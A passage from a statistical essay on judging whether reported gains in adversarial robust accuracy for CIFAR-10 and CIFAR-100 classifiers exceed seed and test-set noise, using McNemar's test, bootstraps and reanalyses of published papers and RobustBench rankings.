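| A right under attack | 4,350 | 800 | 5,150 |
| A wrong under attack | 700 | 4,150 | 4,850 |

Network A has a robust accuracy of 51.5% and network B has 50.5%. They agree on 8,500 images, so the whole gap comes from the 1,500 discordant images, which one network gets right under attack and the other gets wrong.

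McNemar's test asks whether the discordant images favour one network more than chance would explain. If the networks are equally robust, each discordant image is as likely to favour A as B. The number favouring A then behaves like the number of heads in 1,500 coin tosses, which is the exact form of the test in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). The exact form is safer when there are only a few dozen discordant images, but with this many, a normal approximation works well. If b images favour A and c favour B,

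$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{800-700}{\sqrt{1500}}=2.58$$

Two equally robust networks would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 1% of the time. Thomas Dietterich compared such tests in 1998. According to *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018), he preferred McNemar's test to one that treats the two accuracies as independent.

To get a confidence interval, score each image 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. The average score is the difference in robust accuracy, δ. The average squared score is the share of discordant images, d. The variance of one score is therefore d − δ², and the standard error of the difference is

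$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{d-\delta^2}{n}}$$

For a one-point gap, δ² is only 0.0001, so d almost entirely determines the result. With n = 10,000:

| Comparison | Standard error, points | 95% interval, points | Gap detected 80% of the time, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired, d = 10% | 0.32 | ±0.62 | 0.9 |
| Paired, d = 15% | 0.39 | ±0.76 | 1.1 |
| Paired, d = 20% | 0.45 | ±0.88 | 1.3 |
| Unpaired, both near 50% | 0.71 | ±1.39 | 2.0 |

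In the invented example, the paired interval runs from 0.24 to 1.76 points. The unpaired interval runs from −0.39 to 2.39 points and includes zero, so an unpaired comparison would not detect the difference.

No measured value of d for two adversarially trained networks seems to have been published. The coin-flip estimate for two runs of the same recipe was 10.6%, and two different methods probably disagree more. d can't be calculated from robust accuracies alone. With accuracies of 51.5% and 50.5%, it could be anything from 1% to 98%. To let readers calculate it, authors would need to publish a 1 or 0 for every image and network, which takes almost no space.

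A result that only just reaches significance may not hold up under another version of the same test or on new data. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, describes two language models 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions. The normal-approximation version of McNemar's test gave p = 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 limit, but the exact version gave p = 0.054. If the true gap equalled the measured one, a repeat of the comparison on the same number of new questions would find it significant only about half the time.

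Power is the chance of detecting a real difference. For 80% power, the true gap must be 2.80 standard errors, the 1.96 needed for significance plus a margin of 0.84. Solving for the number of images gives n = 7.85d/δ², or about 11,800 images for a gap δ of one point with d = 15%. Kotawala warns that manually adjusting the output of an unpaired-test calculator for pairing can easily give half the correct number.

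### Several runs of each method

McNemar's test compares two particular networks. To compare two training methods, an author can train K networks with each method, test all of them on the same n images, and subtract one method's average robust accuracy from the other's.

The difference varies for two reasons. On a fixed set of images, new runs would change each method's average, with variance σ²/K, where σ is that method's seed spread. With unlimited runs, new images would still change the difference, because some images suit one method better than the other. Let a_i and b_i be the two methods' per-image success rates on image i, meaning the share of runs that get it right under attack. The law of total variance gives

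$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{difference})=\frac{\omega^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{K},\qquad \omega^2=\mathrm{Var}(a_i-b_i)$$

More runs shrink the seed part, on the right, but not the image part, ω²/n. The image part would be zero if every image were equally hard for both methods.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a similar split for language models, where K is the number of answers sampled per question and adding questions shrinks both parts. Training seeds differ from sampled answers because one seed affects the network's results on every image. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, warns that training seeds can therefore correlate errors across a test. If some runs produce networks that really are better, adding images will not remove that part of the seed variance.

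With one run of each method and independent errors, the total variance is d/n (ignoring δ²), and subtracting the seed part gives an estimate of the image part. For d = 15% and a seed spread of 0.23 points, the total is 0.150 squared points and the seed part is 2 × 0.23² = 0.106. That leaves 0.044 for the images, which is a standard deviation of 0.21 points.

| Runs per method | 95% interval, d = 15% | 95% interval, d = 20% |
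|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.76 points | ±0.88 points |
| 3 | ±0.55 | ±0.71 |
| 5 | ±0.50 | ±0.67 |
| 10 | ±0.46 | ±0.63 |
| No limit | ±0.41 | ±0.60 |

Here d is the share of discordant images between single runs, meaning images that only one of the two runs classifies correctly. Extra runs improve a comparison more than they improve the estimate of a single method's accuracy, because pairing has already removed much of the error from sampling test images. Most of the benefit comes from the first three runs.

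Wang found a similar pattern in language models, where the randomness of the answers usually added more error to a paired comparison than the choice of questions did. On a coding benchmark with 164 questions, two models needed to be about 11 points apart for an unpaired test to separate them. Pairing and averaging over many answers reduced the required gap to between 2 and 4 points.

### What Welch's t-test leaves out

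Authors with several runs often use Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spreads:

$$t=\frac{\bar A-\bar B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/K_A+s_B^2/K_B}}$$

Here s is the standard deviation measured over a method's runs. With five similar runs per method, the threshold for t is about 2.31 instead of 1.96. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) applies the test to two reinforcement-learning algorithms. Their difference was not significant with five runs each but was significant with ten.

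On a fixed test set, Welch's test accounts only for variance between seeds. It can show that one method is better on average on these 10,000 images, but it doesn't account for how the gap might change on new ones. With 50 runs per method and a standard deviation of 0.23 points across seeds, the standard error of the gap is about 0.05 points, so a gap of 0.15 points would look highly significant. But the standard error from sampling the test images could alone be 0.21 points, which is larger than the gap.

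### From per-image results to an interval

In a hypothetical example, an author trains five networks with a new method and five with a baseline, then attacks all ten on the CIFAR-10 test set.

- New method: 51.9, 51.4, 51.7, 51.5 and 52.0%, with a mean of 51.7% and a standard deviation of 0.25 points
- Baseline: 50.8, 51.1, 50.6, 51.2 and 50.8%, with a mean of 50.9% and a standard deviation of 0.24 points

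The gain is 0.8 points. For each image, the author subtracts the share of baseline runs that got it right from the share of new-method runs that did:

| Image | New method | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A truck | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| A deer | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +0.6 |
| A cat | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −0.2 |

The per-image differences average 0.008 over all 10,000 images, which is the 0.8-point gain. If their standard deviation is 0.26, the standard error is 0.26/√10,000 = 0.0026, or 0.26 points, and the 95% interval is 0.8 ± 0.51 points. This interval already includes seed variation that is independent from image to image, because that variation makes the per-image differences noisier. It leaves out only real differences in quality between runs.

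A bootstrap can include those too. It imitates repeating the experiment by resampling the data:

1. Draw five runs of the new method at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do the same separately for the baseline.
2. Draw 10,000 images with replacement, and use the same draw for both methods.
3. Calculate the difference in average robust accuracy.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

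*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) introduced this procedure for the language model BERT. It compared two ways of reducing gender bias, using 25 pretrained models for each and a test built on 60 occupations. Resampling only the models gave p = 0.005, and resampling only the occupations gave p = 0.053. Resampling both gave p = 0.132, so the apparent improvement was no longer significant.

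For robust accuracy, the two-level bootstrap may be too cautious. If errors are independent, seed noise widens the interval when the bootstrap resamples images, again when it resamples runs, and once more through their combination. With five runs, the bootstrap counts this noise 2.6 times. Sellam and colleagues proved that their method works as the numbers of models and test examples both grow large, but this noise becomes negligible in that limit.

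| Calculation | 95% interval for the invented gain | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Welch's test | 0.44 to 1.16 points | Runs only |
| Per-image averages | 0.29 to 1.31 | Images, and independent errors between runs |
| Sum of those two variances | 0.20 to 1.40 | Both, counting independent errors twice |
| Two-level bootstrap | About 0.16 to 1.44 | Both, counting independent errors 2.6 times |

All four intervals exclude zero. If only some did, the author could estimate the distribution-wise spread with Jordan's formula and add only that part of the seed variance to the per-image interval.

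*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) describes another version, which bootstraps the test data for each seed and pools the results into one interval. That interval is for a single new run, so it does not narrow in proportion to the number of runs.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose an author wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gain Δ on a fixed test set, and both methods have seed spread σ. The standard error of the difference is σ√(2/K), and Δ must be 2.80 times as large. Solving for K gives

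$$K=2\times 2.80^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2\approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

The rule assumes that the spread is already known. Estimating it from the same runs raises the threshold for significance, which adds about one run per method, or two when K is very small. The fourth column below includes this correction. The training times are based on Gowal and colleagues' figure of an hour and a half per run on 32 TPU cores.

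| Seed spread, points | True gain, points | Runs per method by the rule | Runs per method with a t-test | Training time for both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 16 | 17 | 51 hours |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 18 hours |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 hours |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 64 | 64 | 192 hours |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 16 | 17 | 51 hours |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 18 hours |

Testing also requires compute. AutoAttack took 11.8 GPU-hours on one of the larger CIFAR-10 networks, so testing 34 networks of that size would take about 400 GPU-hours.

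These numbers apply only to the 10,000 images in the test set. For a claim about new images, more runs cannot reduce the error from sampling images. With d = 15% and a seed spread of 0.23 points, even unlimited runs would detect only gains of about 0.6 points or more with 80% power. With d = 20%, the limit is about 0.9 points. Detecting a one-point gain would take two runs per method in the first case and four in the second, if the interval is calculated from per-image results and errors are independent.

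*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends choosing the number of runs from a pilot of about ten seeds and the smallest improvement that matters. But if a ten-seed pilot suggests 16 runs, the number actually needed could be anywhere from about 8 to 54, based on the 95% interval for the spread across seeds.

With very few runs, some tests cannot reach significance. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) trains each setting with the same four seeds and notes that even four wins out of four would not give p < 0.05 in a sign test, which counts only wins and losses. Four wins or four losses would happen by chance 12.5% of the time. A sign test needs at least six pairs to reach p < 0.05.

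### Varying everything at once

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, argue for varying more than the seed between runs. They studied five tasks, including ordinary training on CIFAR-10, and repeated training 200 times for each source of variation. The choice of data produced the most variance. Weight initialization, which researchers vary most often, generally produced less than half as much.

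They recommend varying as many sources as possible in every run, including the split between training and test data. This may seem likely to make the average less precise, but it does the opposite. Runs that share a data split or a set of tuned hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) also share whatever luck came with it, and averaging cannot remove shared luck. If single runs have variance v and correlation ρ, the average of k runs has variance

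$$\frac{v}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho v$$

The second term does not vanish as k grows. When Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the initialization, even 100 runs were at best about as informative as two fully independent ones. Ideally, each run would also repeat the hyperparameter search, but 100 such runs took 1,070 hours. Tuning once and varying everything else was the next best option and took 21 hours.

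For adversarial training, the most useful thing to vary besides the seed is probably the data split, since Summers and Dinneen found that varying any one source of training randomness produces nearly as much spread as varying them all. Using new test images in each run would also let the error from test-set sampling shrink with more runs, although the splits would overlap because CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images. However, the results would no longer be comparable with RobustBench or with published figures on the standard test set.

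Bouthillier and colleagues also propose judging methods by P(A > B), the probability that one run of method A beats one run of method B. To estimate it, the experimenter trains both methods on the same splits and counts how often A beats B. A bootstrap then gives a confidence interval. They accept A as better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75.

In their simulations, comparing single runs by a fixed threshold found a false improvement about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful ones. With 50 runs per method, the P(A > B) rule reduced these rates to about 5% and 30%. They recommend at least 29 paired runs, which means 58 trainings, or 87 hours at Gowal and colleagues' training speed.

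A probability of 0.75 is a low threshold for robust accuracy. On a fixed test set, if both methods have a seed spread of 0.25 points, a gain of 0.24 points is enough to reach it. Passing the rule also doesn't establish that the probability is at least 0.75, because only the upper end of the interval has to exceed that value. P(A > B) is most useful to someone who plans to train once and wants to know how likely the new method is to do better.

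### When only one run is affordable

Many researchers object that they lack the resources for repeated runs, and for large models they are often right. One BERT pretraining run took Sellam and colleagues four and a half days on 16 TPU chips, and they needed 25 runs for each method. Huang and colleagues trained robust networks with up to 50 million generated images. If researchers had to run every experiment ten times, they would learn less about large networks, where a method's benefits may differ from those on small ones.

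One run per method is enough to compare the two trained networks themselves, and McNemar's test is the right test for that comparison. Bouthillier and colleagues note that when researchers compare finished models they did not train, the test data are the only source of variation.

One run can also support a claim about the methods, if runs of the same method hardly differ in true quality. Jordan concludes that one run per setting is enough in that case, because the paired interval already includes independent errors between runs. But nobody has measured the distribution-wise spread for PGD adversarial training. The next table gives the gain needed for significance at the 5% level under different assumptions, with 10,000 test images and one run of each method:

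| Distribution-wise spread | d = 15% | d = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 points | 0.88 points |
| 0.15 points | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 0.23 points | 0.99 | 1.08 |

In the last row, real differences between runs are as large as the whole seed spread that Gowal and colleagues measured, but the required gain is only about 0.2 points higher than in the first row. The table does not cover methods whose runs sometimes collapse, and using it for a much larger network requires assuming that the network's seed spread is similar.

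An author could improve the comparison without retraining the large network. On ImageNet, they could test on all 50,000 validation images instead of 5,000. With d = 15%, this would narrow the paired interval from ±1.07 to ±0.34 points, but the attack would take about ten times as much compute. They could also repeat the comparison many times on a small network, which would reveal an unstable method.

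If the baseline has only one run but the new method has several, Sellam and colleagues recommend calculating an interval for the new method and reporting where the baseline falls relative to it. They advise caution because one run gives no information about how much the baseline varies.

### Testing many comparisons

A paper that compares its method with five baselines on two data sets makes ten comparisons. If none of the differences were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 40%.

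The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons, so each of the ten comparisons must reach p < 0.005. For d = 15% and one run per method, this raises the required gap from 0.76 to 1.09 points. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection against false positives. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Both methods remain valid when the comparisons share a network or a test set.

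Anyone comparing several methods has to decide what counts as one family of comparisons before looking at the results. A leaderboard of ten models has nine comparisons between neighbours but 45 between all pairs. Kotawala examined 40 pairs of language models and found that 11 gaps were too small for the test to detect with 80% power. After a Bonferroni correction, the number rose to 14. Bouthillier and colleagues point out that with hundreds of entries, the correction becomes so strict that choosing a single winner is partly arbitrary. They suggest highlighting every method that falls within the error of the best one.

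A correction covers only the comparisons that the author counts. It does not remove the bias from reporting the best of several runs.

### Recent guidance on error bars

Most recent guidance on error bars concerns language models, but much of it applies to robust accuracy, which is also an average of ones and zeros. Miller recommends reporting each difference with its standard error, its confidence interval and the correlation between the two models' results. Readers could use the correlation to check the interval, since a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to d = 15% for two networks near 50%. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) warns that leaderboards without standard errors or intervals present every difference as meaningful.

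Kotawala suggests also reporting the ratio of the number of test items available to the number needed for 80% power. In the example with 1,500 discordant images, the ratio is 10,000/11,800, or 0.85, even though McNemar's test gave p = 0.01. A ratio below 1 means that if the true gap equaled the measured one, a test set of this size would fail to detect it more than 20% of the time. It doesn't invalidate a significant result.

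Readers who have only the published accuracies can use Wang's rule of thumb from language models, that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's accuracy. At 50% accuracy on 10,000 images, this gives an interval of ±0.98 points and implies that d = 25%. Robust networks trained on the same data may disagree less than that, so the rule probably overstates their standard error.

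*REFORM-3D* (2026), a paper on medical imaging models, reproduces a checklist on which authors are asked to state what their error bars measure, which sources of variation they include and how they calculated them. In its response, the paper reports that its error bars cover repeated evaluation of fixed networks, not new pretraining runs.

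## Which published gains hold up once both errors are counted?

Published gains of more than one point usually hold up after accounting for both seed variation and test-set sampling error, while gains below about 0.6 points rarely do. Whether gains in between hold up depends on the share of images that only one of the two models classifies correctly under attack, which the papers don't report.

### Margins and verdicts

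When each method has one run, a gap on 10,000 images must exceed 0.62 points to be distinguishable from noise if 10% of the images are discordant (only one of the two models gets them right), and 0.88 points if 20% are. Two different methods should rarely have a discordant share below 10%, because the coin-flip estimate for two runs of a single recipe is 10.6%. In the table below, a gain "holds" if it exceeds the margin at 20%, is "within noise" if it falls short of the margin at 10%, and is "undecided" in between.

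The ten-run baseline of Gowal and colleagues allows narrower margins. If seed variation were the only error, one run of another method would have to differ from that baseline by at least 0.55 points, or 0.59 with extra data. At 10% discordance, seed variation explains all the disagreement between networks, so these margins do not change. At 20%, sampling of test images adds ±0.60 points, which raises the first margin to √(0.55² + 0.60²) = 0.81 points. With extra data, the slightly larger seed spread explains more of the disagreement, so image sampling adds only ±0.54 points and the margin becomes √(0.59² + 0.54²) = 0.80 points.

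All these margins assume independent errors. If accuracy on the full test distribution also varied between runs, with a spread of 0.15 points, the margins for single runs would grow by about 0.1 points.

This section also uses *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which measured the effect of training details that most papers overlook, and *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2023), which proposed a method called ADR. The margins and verdicts are calculated here from published figures and do not appear in any of the papers.

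| Source | Comparison | Runs | Gain, points | 95% margin, points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | TRADES against PGD training | 1 against 10 | +1.11 | ±0.55 to 0.81 | Holds |
| Gowal and colleagues | MART against PGD training | 1 against 10 | +1.13 | ±0.55 to 0.81 | Holds |
| Gowal and colleagues | Weight averaging | 1 against 10 | +1.41 | ±0.55 to 0.81 | Holds |
| Gowal and colleagues | SiLU activation | 1 against 10 | +0.80 | ±0.55 to 0.81 | Undecided |
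| Gowal and colleagues | TRADES, extra data | 1 against 10 | +1.04 | ±0.59 to 0.80 | Holds |
| Gowal and colleagues | MART, extra data | 1 against 10 | −0.16 | ±0.59 to 0.80 | Within noise |
| Gowal and colleagues | Weight averaging, extra data | 1 against 10 | +0.73 | ±0.59 to 0.80 | Undecided |
| Gowal and colleagues | SiLU activation, extra data | 1 against 10 | +1.13 | ±0.59 to 0.80 | Holds |
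| Gowal and colleagues | 1 million extra images against 500,000 | 1 against 1 | −0.23 | ±0.62 to 0.88 | Within noise |
| Pang and colleagues | Label smoothing of 0.2, ResNet-18 | 1 against 1 | +0.69 | ±0.62 to 0.88 | Undecided |
| Pang and colleagues | Warm-up, six settings | 1 against 1 | −0.39 to −0.03 | ±0.62 to 0.88 | Within noise |
| Pang and colleagues | Weight decay of 0.0005 against 0.0001 | 1 against 1 | +5.76 | ±0.62 to 0.88 | Holds |
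| Wu and colleagues | ADR, 100-step PGD | 5 against 5 | +2.31 | ±0.46 to 0.77 | Holds |
| Wu and colleagues | ADR, AutoAttack | 1 against 1 | +1.57 | ±0.62 to 0.88 | Holds |
| Wu and colleagues | ADR against the best earlier method, CIFAR-100 | 1 against 1 | +0.30 | ±0.62 to 0.88 | Within noise |
| *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* | Two versions of the new method | 3 against 3 | +0.9 | ±1.5 (seeds only) | Within noise |
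| *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* | New method against the best competitor, PGD | 5 against 1 | +0.46 | ±0.48 (seeds only) | Within noise |

### TRADES, MART and smaller changes to training

Gowal and colleagues report each single result from the better of two runs, chosen on validation images. That choice can add at most 0.13 points on average, too little to overturn the results for TRADES or weight averaging without extra data. Multiple testing is a greater concern, because a Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons raises the margin in the setting without extra data to between 0.89 and 1.24 points, which leaves the results for TRADES and MART undecided.

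Averaged over the two data settings, the gain is 1.08 points for TRADES, 1.07 for weight averaging and 0.97 for SiLU, a smooth replacement for the usual activation function. The margin of error for such an average is between 0.37 and 0.71 points, so all three gains hold up. MART's average gain of 0.49 points falls within that range and remains undecided. Its two results differ by 1.29 points, more than chance would easily produce, so MART may help only when training data are scarce.

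SiLU and the weight-averaging rate were each the best of several options that Gowal and colleagues tried, and selecting the best result favours lucky ones. But SiLU came first in both settings, while the other activation functions changed order. Noise alone would reorder those others if the true differences among them were small.

Single runs don't support some of the paper's finer conclusions. With TRADES, Gowal and colleagues compared two ways of making the training attacks. One led by 0.85 points without extra data and trailed by 0.47 with it. They concluded that the better method depends on the amount of data, but the first gap is undecided and the second is within noise.

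They also describe a "sweet spot" in the number of extra images. Increasing the number from 200,000 to 500,000 raised robust accuracy from 57.29% to 59.12%, a gain of 1.83 points, which is well above the combined error. A further increase to 1 million lowered accuracy to 58.89%, and they call this step detrimental. But that 0.23-point drop comes from comparing one run at each size, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 1.1 points to a gain of 0.65. The data do support the weaker claim that the second increase helped less than the first.

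Other groups' results also favor TRADES over PGD training. When Pang and colleagues used the same weight decay for both methods, TRADES was 0.96 to 1.87 points more accurate under AutoAttack in four comparisons. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, it led by 1.29 points. Including Gowal and colleagues' two results, TRADES led in all seven comparisons, by an average of 1.31 points, and seed variation cannot plausibly explain all seven leads.

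All seven comparisons used the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so repeating them did not reduce the error from sampling images. At 20% discordance, that error is ±0.60 points, well below TRADES's 1.31-point advantage over PGD training. But the advantage may not extend to other data. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, TRADES was 0.24 points behind PGD training on CIFAR-100 and 0.71 behind on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

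### Label smoothing, warm-up and weight decay

Pang and colleagues started from one PGD training recipe, changed one detail at a time, and ran each version once. One change was label smoothing, which trains the network on labels that assign, for example, 80% to "cat" and spread the rest over the other classes. AutoAttack accuracy rose from 48.51% to 49.20% on a ResNet-18 with smoothing of 0.2, and from 52.19% to 53.00% on a larger WRN-34-10. Taken alone, neither gain is enough to decide whether smoothing helps.

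Their warm-up experiments provide a better baseline by accident. Warm-up means raising the learning rate or the attack budget gradually over the first 10 to 20 epochs. Pang and colleagues tried six versions and found little effect. If warm-up really does nothing, these six networks and the original baseline amount to seven runs of one recipe:

- Baseline: 48.51%
- Learning-rate warm-up: 48.26, 48.12 and 48.37%
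- Attack-budget warm-up: 48.44, 48.17 and 48.48%

Their standard deviation is 0.15 points, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.34. That interval includes the 0.23 points that Gowal and colleagues measured on a larger network.

The baseline is also the highest of the seven runs, 0.17 points above their mean of 48.34%. It was probably a slightly lucky run, which would make label smoothing look less effective than it is. The four smoothing strengths that Pang and colleagues tried on this network average 49.01%, 0.67 points above the seven-run mean. The margin for this comparison is between 0.28 and 0.66 points, so the gain slightly exceeds even the top of that range. This conclusion treats the four strengths as one method and assumes that warm-up has no effect. Pang and colleagues also warn that label smoothing can mask gradients, so its gains need to be tested with careful attacks.

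Weight decay had a far larger effect than either. It shrinks the network's weights slightly at every training step, and papers usually mention it only in a list of settings. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 on the WRN-34-10 increased robust accuracy by 7.15 points under ten-step PGD, from 49.45% to 56.60%, and by 5.76 points under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, so anyone who tuned weight decay on unattacked images would have missed the effect.

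Of the 21 adversarial training papers that Pang and colleagues surveyed, nine used a weight decay of 0.0002, eight used 0.0005 and four used 0.0001. Moving from 0.0002 to 0.0005 raises robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.47 points for PGD training on the WRN-34-10, and by between 2.3 and 3.8 points for TRADES. A new method that uses 0.0005 could therefore beat a published baseline that used 0.0002 by three points even if the method itself contributes nothing. More seeds or test images would reduce the uncertainty in that gap but wouldn't correct for the difference in weight decay.

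Another experiment in the same paper shows a harmful change that is barely visible under a weak attack. Some methods stop the training attack early on images that the network already gets wrong. Three versions of this lowered robust accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.9 points under ten-step PGD, but by 1.9 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack losses are well above the noise.

### A gain repeated over five runs

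ADR replaces the fixed labels in adversarial training with softer ones. It mixes the true label with probabilities from a copy of the network whose weights are a running average, so that the correct class always has the highest probability. Wu and colleagues trained five ResNet-18s with ordinary PGD adversarial training and five with ADR, then attacked all ten with 100-step PGD.

Ordinary training averaged 52.60% and ADR averaged 54.91%. The worst ADR run scored 54.73%, which is 1.93 points above the best ordinary run at 52.80%. The paper reports standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.13 points, which become 0.20 and 0.14 after dividing by four instead of five, as is usual for five runs. Welch's test gives a gain of 2.31 ± 0.26 points. Including sampling error from the test images widens the margin to ±0.77 points at 20% discordance, which is still only a third of the gain.

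Wu and colleagues also take ADR's smaller spread as a sign of greater stability. Five runs are too few to show this, because two equally stable methods would produce standard deviations at least this different about half the time.

The repeated runs used PGD, whereas the paper's main results use AutoAttack on single networks. Judging by their clean accuracies, the main CIFAR-10 networks are the first run from each group of five. Each was the best in its group under PGD, about 0.2 points above the group's mean, so this luck cancels out when the two are compared. Under AutoAttack, ordinary training reaches 48.81% and ADR reaches 50.38%. This gain of 1.57 points holds up, but it is about a third smaller than the gain under PGD.

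ADR's advantage shrinks when other techniques are already in use. Wu and colleagues combined it with weight averaging and adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to withstand small changes to its weights as well as to the images. ADR added 0.46 points over those two techniques on the ResNet-18 and 0.25 on a WRN-34-10, and both gains are within noise. On CIFAR-100, it added 1.14 points on the ResNet-18, which holds up, and 0.87 on the WRN-34-10, which is undecided.

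The ADR paper's claim to the state of the art on CIFAR-100 is weaker. With a WRN-34-10 and no extra data, ADR reached 31.60% robust accuracy, compared with 31.30% for the best earlier method in the paper's table. RobustBench lists a network from that earlier method, with the same architecture and almost identical clean accuracy, at 31.85%, which would put ADR 0.25 points behind. Both gaps are too small to rank the two methods.

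### Gains claimed in 2025 and 2026

The long-tailed study of 2025 also trained its new method five times. The method's average accuracy under PGD was 0.46 points above the best competitor's single result. If the competitor's results vary as much from seed to seed, the margin of error from seeds alone is 0.48 points, so the lead is narrowly inconclusive even before counting the error from sampling images.

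*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports three runs of each method, which give even less certainty. Its attacks can change up to 20 pixels of an image by any amount. Training against them with a single attack step collapsed to 0.0% robust accuracy. The proposed remedy, which combines softer labels, a loss that balances clean against attacked images, and added noise, raised this to 63.0%. That gain is larger than any plausible error from seeds and test-set sampling combined.

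The difference between the two versions of the remedy is smaller than its margin of error. The versions differ in the loss used to make the training attacks, and they scored 63.0 ± 0.7% and 62.1 ± 0.6% over three runs. The difference of 0.9 points has a margin of ±1.5 if the reported ± figures are standard deviations, or ±1.8 if they are variances (the paper uses both words). Pooling the spreads of all four methods that the paper repeated uses more of the data, but the margin is still ±1.1.

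A spread of 0.7 points is suspiciously large for 10,000 images. Independent errors would produce a spread of only 0.5 points even if each image had a 50% chance of being classified correctly. Either the three runs scattered widely by chance, or some were truly better than others. If some were better, repeated training would matter much more here than it seems to for ordinary PGD adversarial training.

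The pooled spread also gives a margin of about ±1.9 points for the paper's single-run results. Adding noise to the training images raised robust accuracy from 61.4% to 63.0%. This 1.6-point gain is within the margin, so it does not hold up here, though it easily would at the seed spread of Gowal and colleagues' networks. The paper also recommends switching on one source of soft labels at epoch 50, which gave 63.0%, compared with 62.8% at epoch 70 and 60.2% at epoch 30. Epoch 50 is better than epoch 30, but its 0.2-point lead over epoch 70 is within the margin.

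Comparing a new attack with an old one involves a different mix of errors, because both run on the same trained network and the training seed doesn't vary. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) modifies the self-adjusting PGD that AutoAttack uses so that it starts with one loss and switches to another. On all 12 public networks tested, the modified attack lowered robust accuracy further than AutoAttack's comparable version, by 0.21 to 1.49 points. The paper doesn't report repeated evaluations, but attack randomness on ordinary networks is only a few hundredths of a point, so the improvement is real.

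Most of that improvement disappeared once the slower targeted attack ran as well. The two combinations then differed by 0.03 points or less on 11 of the 12 networks, and the new version did 0.08 points worse on the other. Differences this small could easily change sign in a rerun of the attacks.

### What leaderboard ranks mean

In April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard listed 98 defended networks, none from a paper dated 2025 or 2026. Of the 97 gaps in robust accuracy between adjacent entries, 70 were smaller than 0.6 percentage points. On the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, 28 of the 37 gaps were also below 0.6 points.

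Some networks next to each other in the ranking are almost tied. A network from 2019 and one from 2021 have robust accuracies of 52.84% and 52.86%, a difference of two images in 10,000. Another pair, at 61.55% and 61.56%, differs by one image. Rerunning AutoAttack with a new seed typically changes a result by one or two images, so it could reverse the order of these pairs even with the same networks and test images.

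Larger groups are just as hard to order. The networks ranked 40th to 51st are all within 0.87 points of each other, which is less than the margin for a single pair at 20% discordance. Someone choosing among these 12 would do better to look at clean accuracy, which ranges from 85.21% to 91.73%, or at network size.

Gaps of several points hold up. A Bonferroni correction for all 4,753 pairs of the 98 networks raises the margin at 20% discordance to about 2.0 points. The top network leads the ninth by six points, three times that margin. A large gap shows that one network is more robust than another, but the difference may come from more training data, more weights or a better weight decay.

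Excluding results that stronger attacks later overturned, the record robust accuracy rose from 65.87% in 2020 to 66.56% in 2021, 70.69% and then 71.07% in 2023, and 73.71% in 2024. The gains of 4.13 and 2.64 points hold up once both errors are counted. The gain of 0.69 points is undecided, and the gain of 0.38 points is within noise.

Averaging a method's lead over two data sets can reduce the error in a close comparison, because the test images are different. A method called Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss is 0.42 points ahead of an earlier method on CIFAR-10 and 0.41 ahead on CIFAR-100, with the same architecture and equally many generated training images. Each lead alone is well within its margin of error. Their average, 0.415 points, falls just short of its own margin, which is between 0.44 and 0.62 points.

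### A gain that a stronger attack reversed

MeanSparse modifies an already adversarially trained network by adding an operation that removes small variations in its internal signals. It raised the AutoAttack accuracy of the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench from 73.71% to 75.28%.

This gain of 1.57 points would pass the tests above. Adding the operation required no retraining, so the seed doesn't affect the comparison, and the two networks probably disagree on far fewer than 20% of images. But the added operation also gives gradient-based attacks less useful gradients. The leaderboard by Croce and colleagues has a separate column for attacks that do better than AutoAttack, which now lists a robust accuracy of 73.10% for the network with the added operation. The stronger attack calculates gradients using a smooth stand-in for that operation, a technique called BPDA.

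| Starting network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
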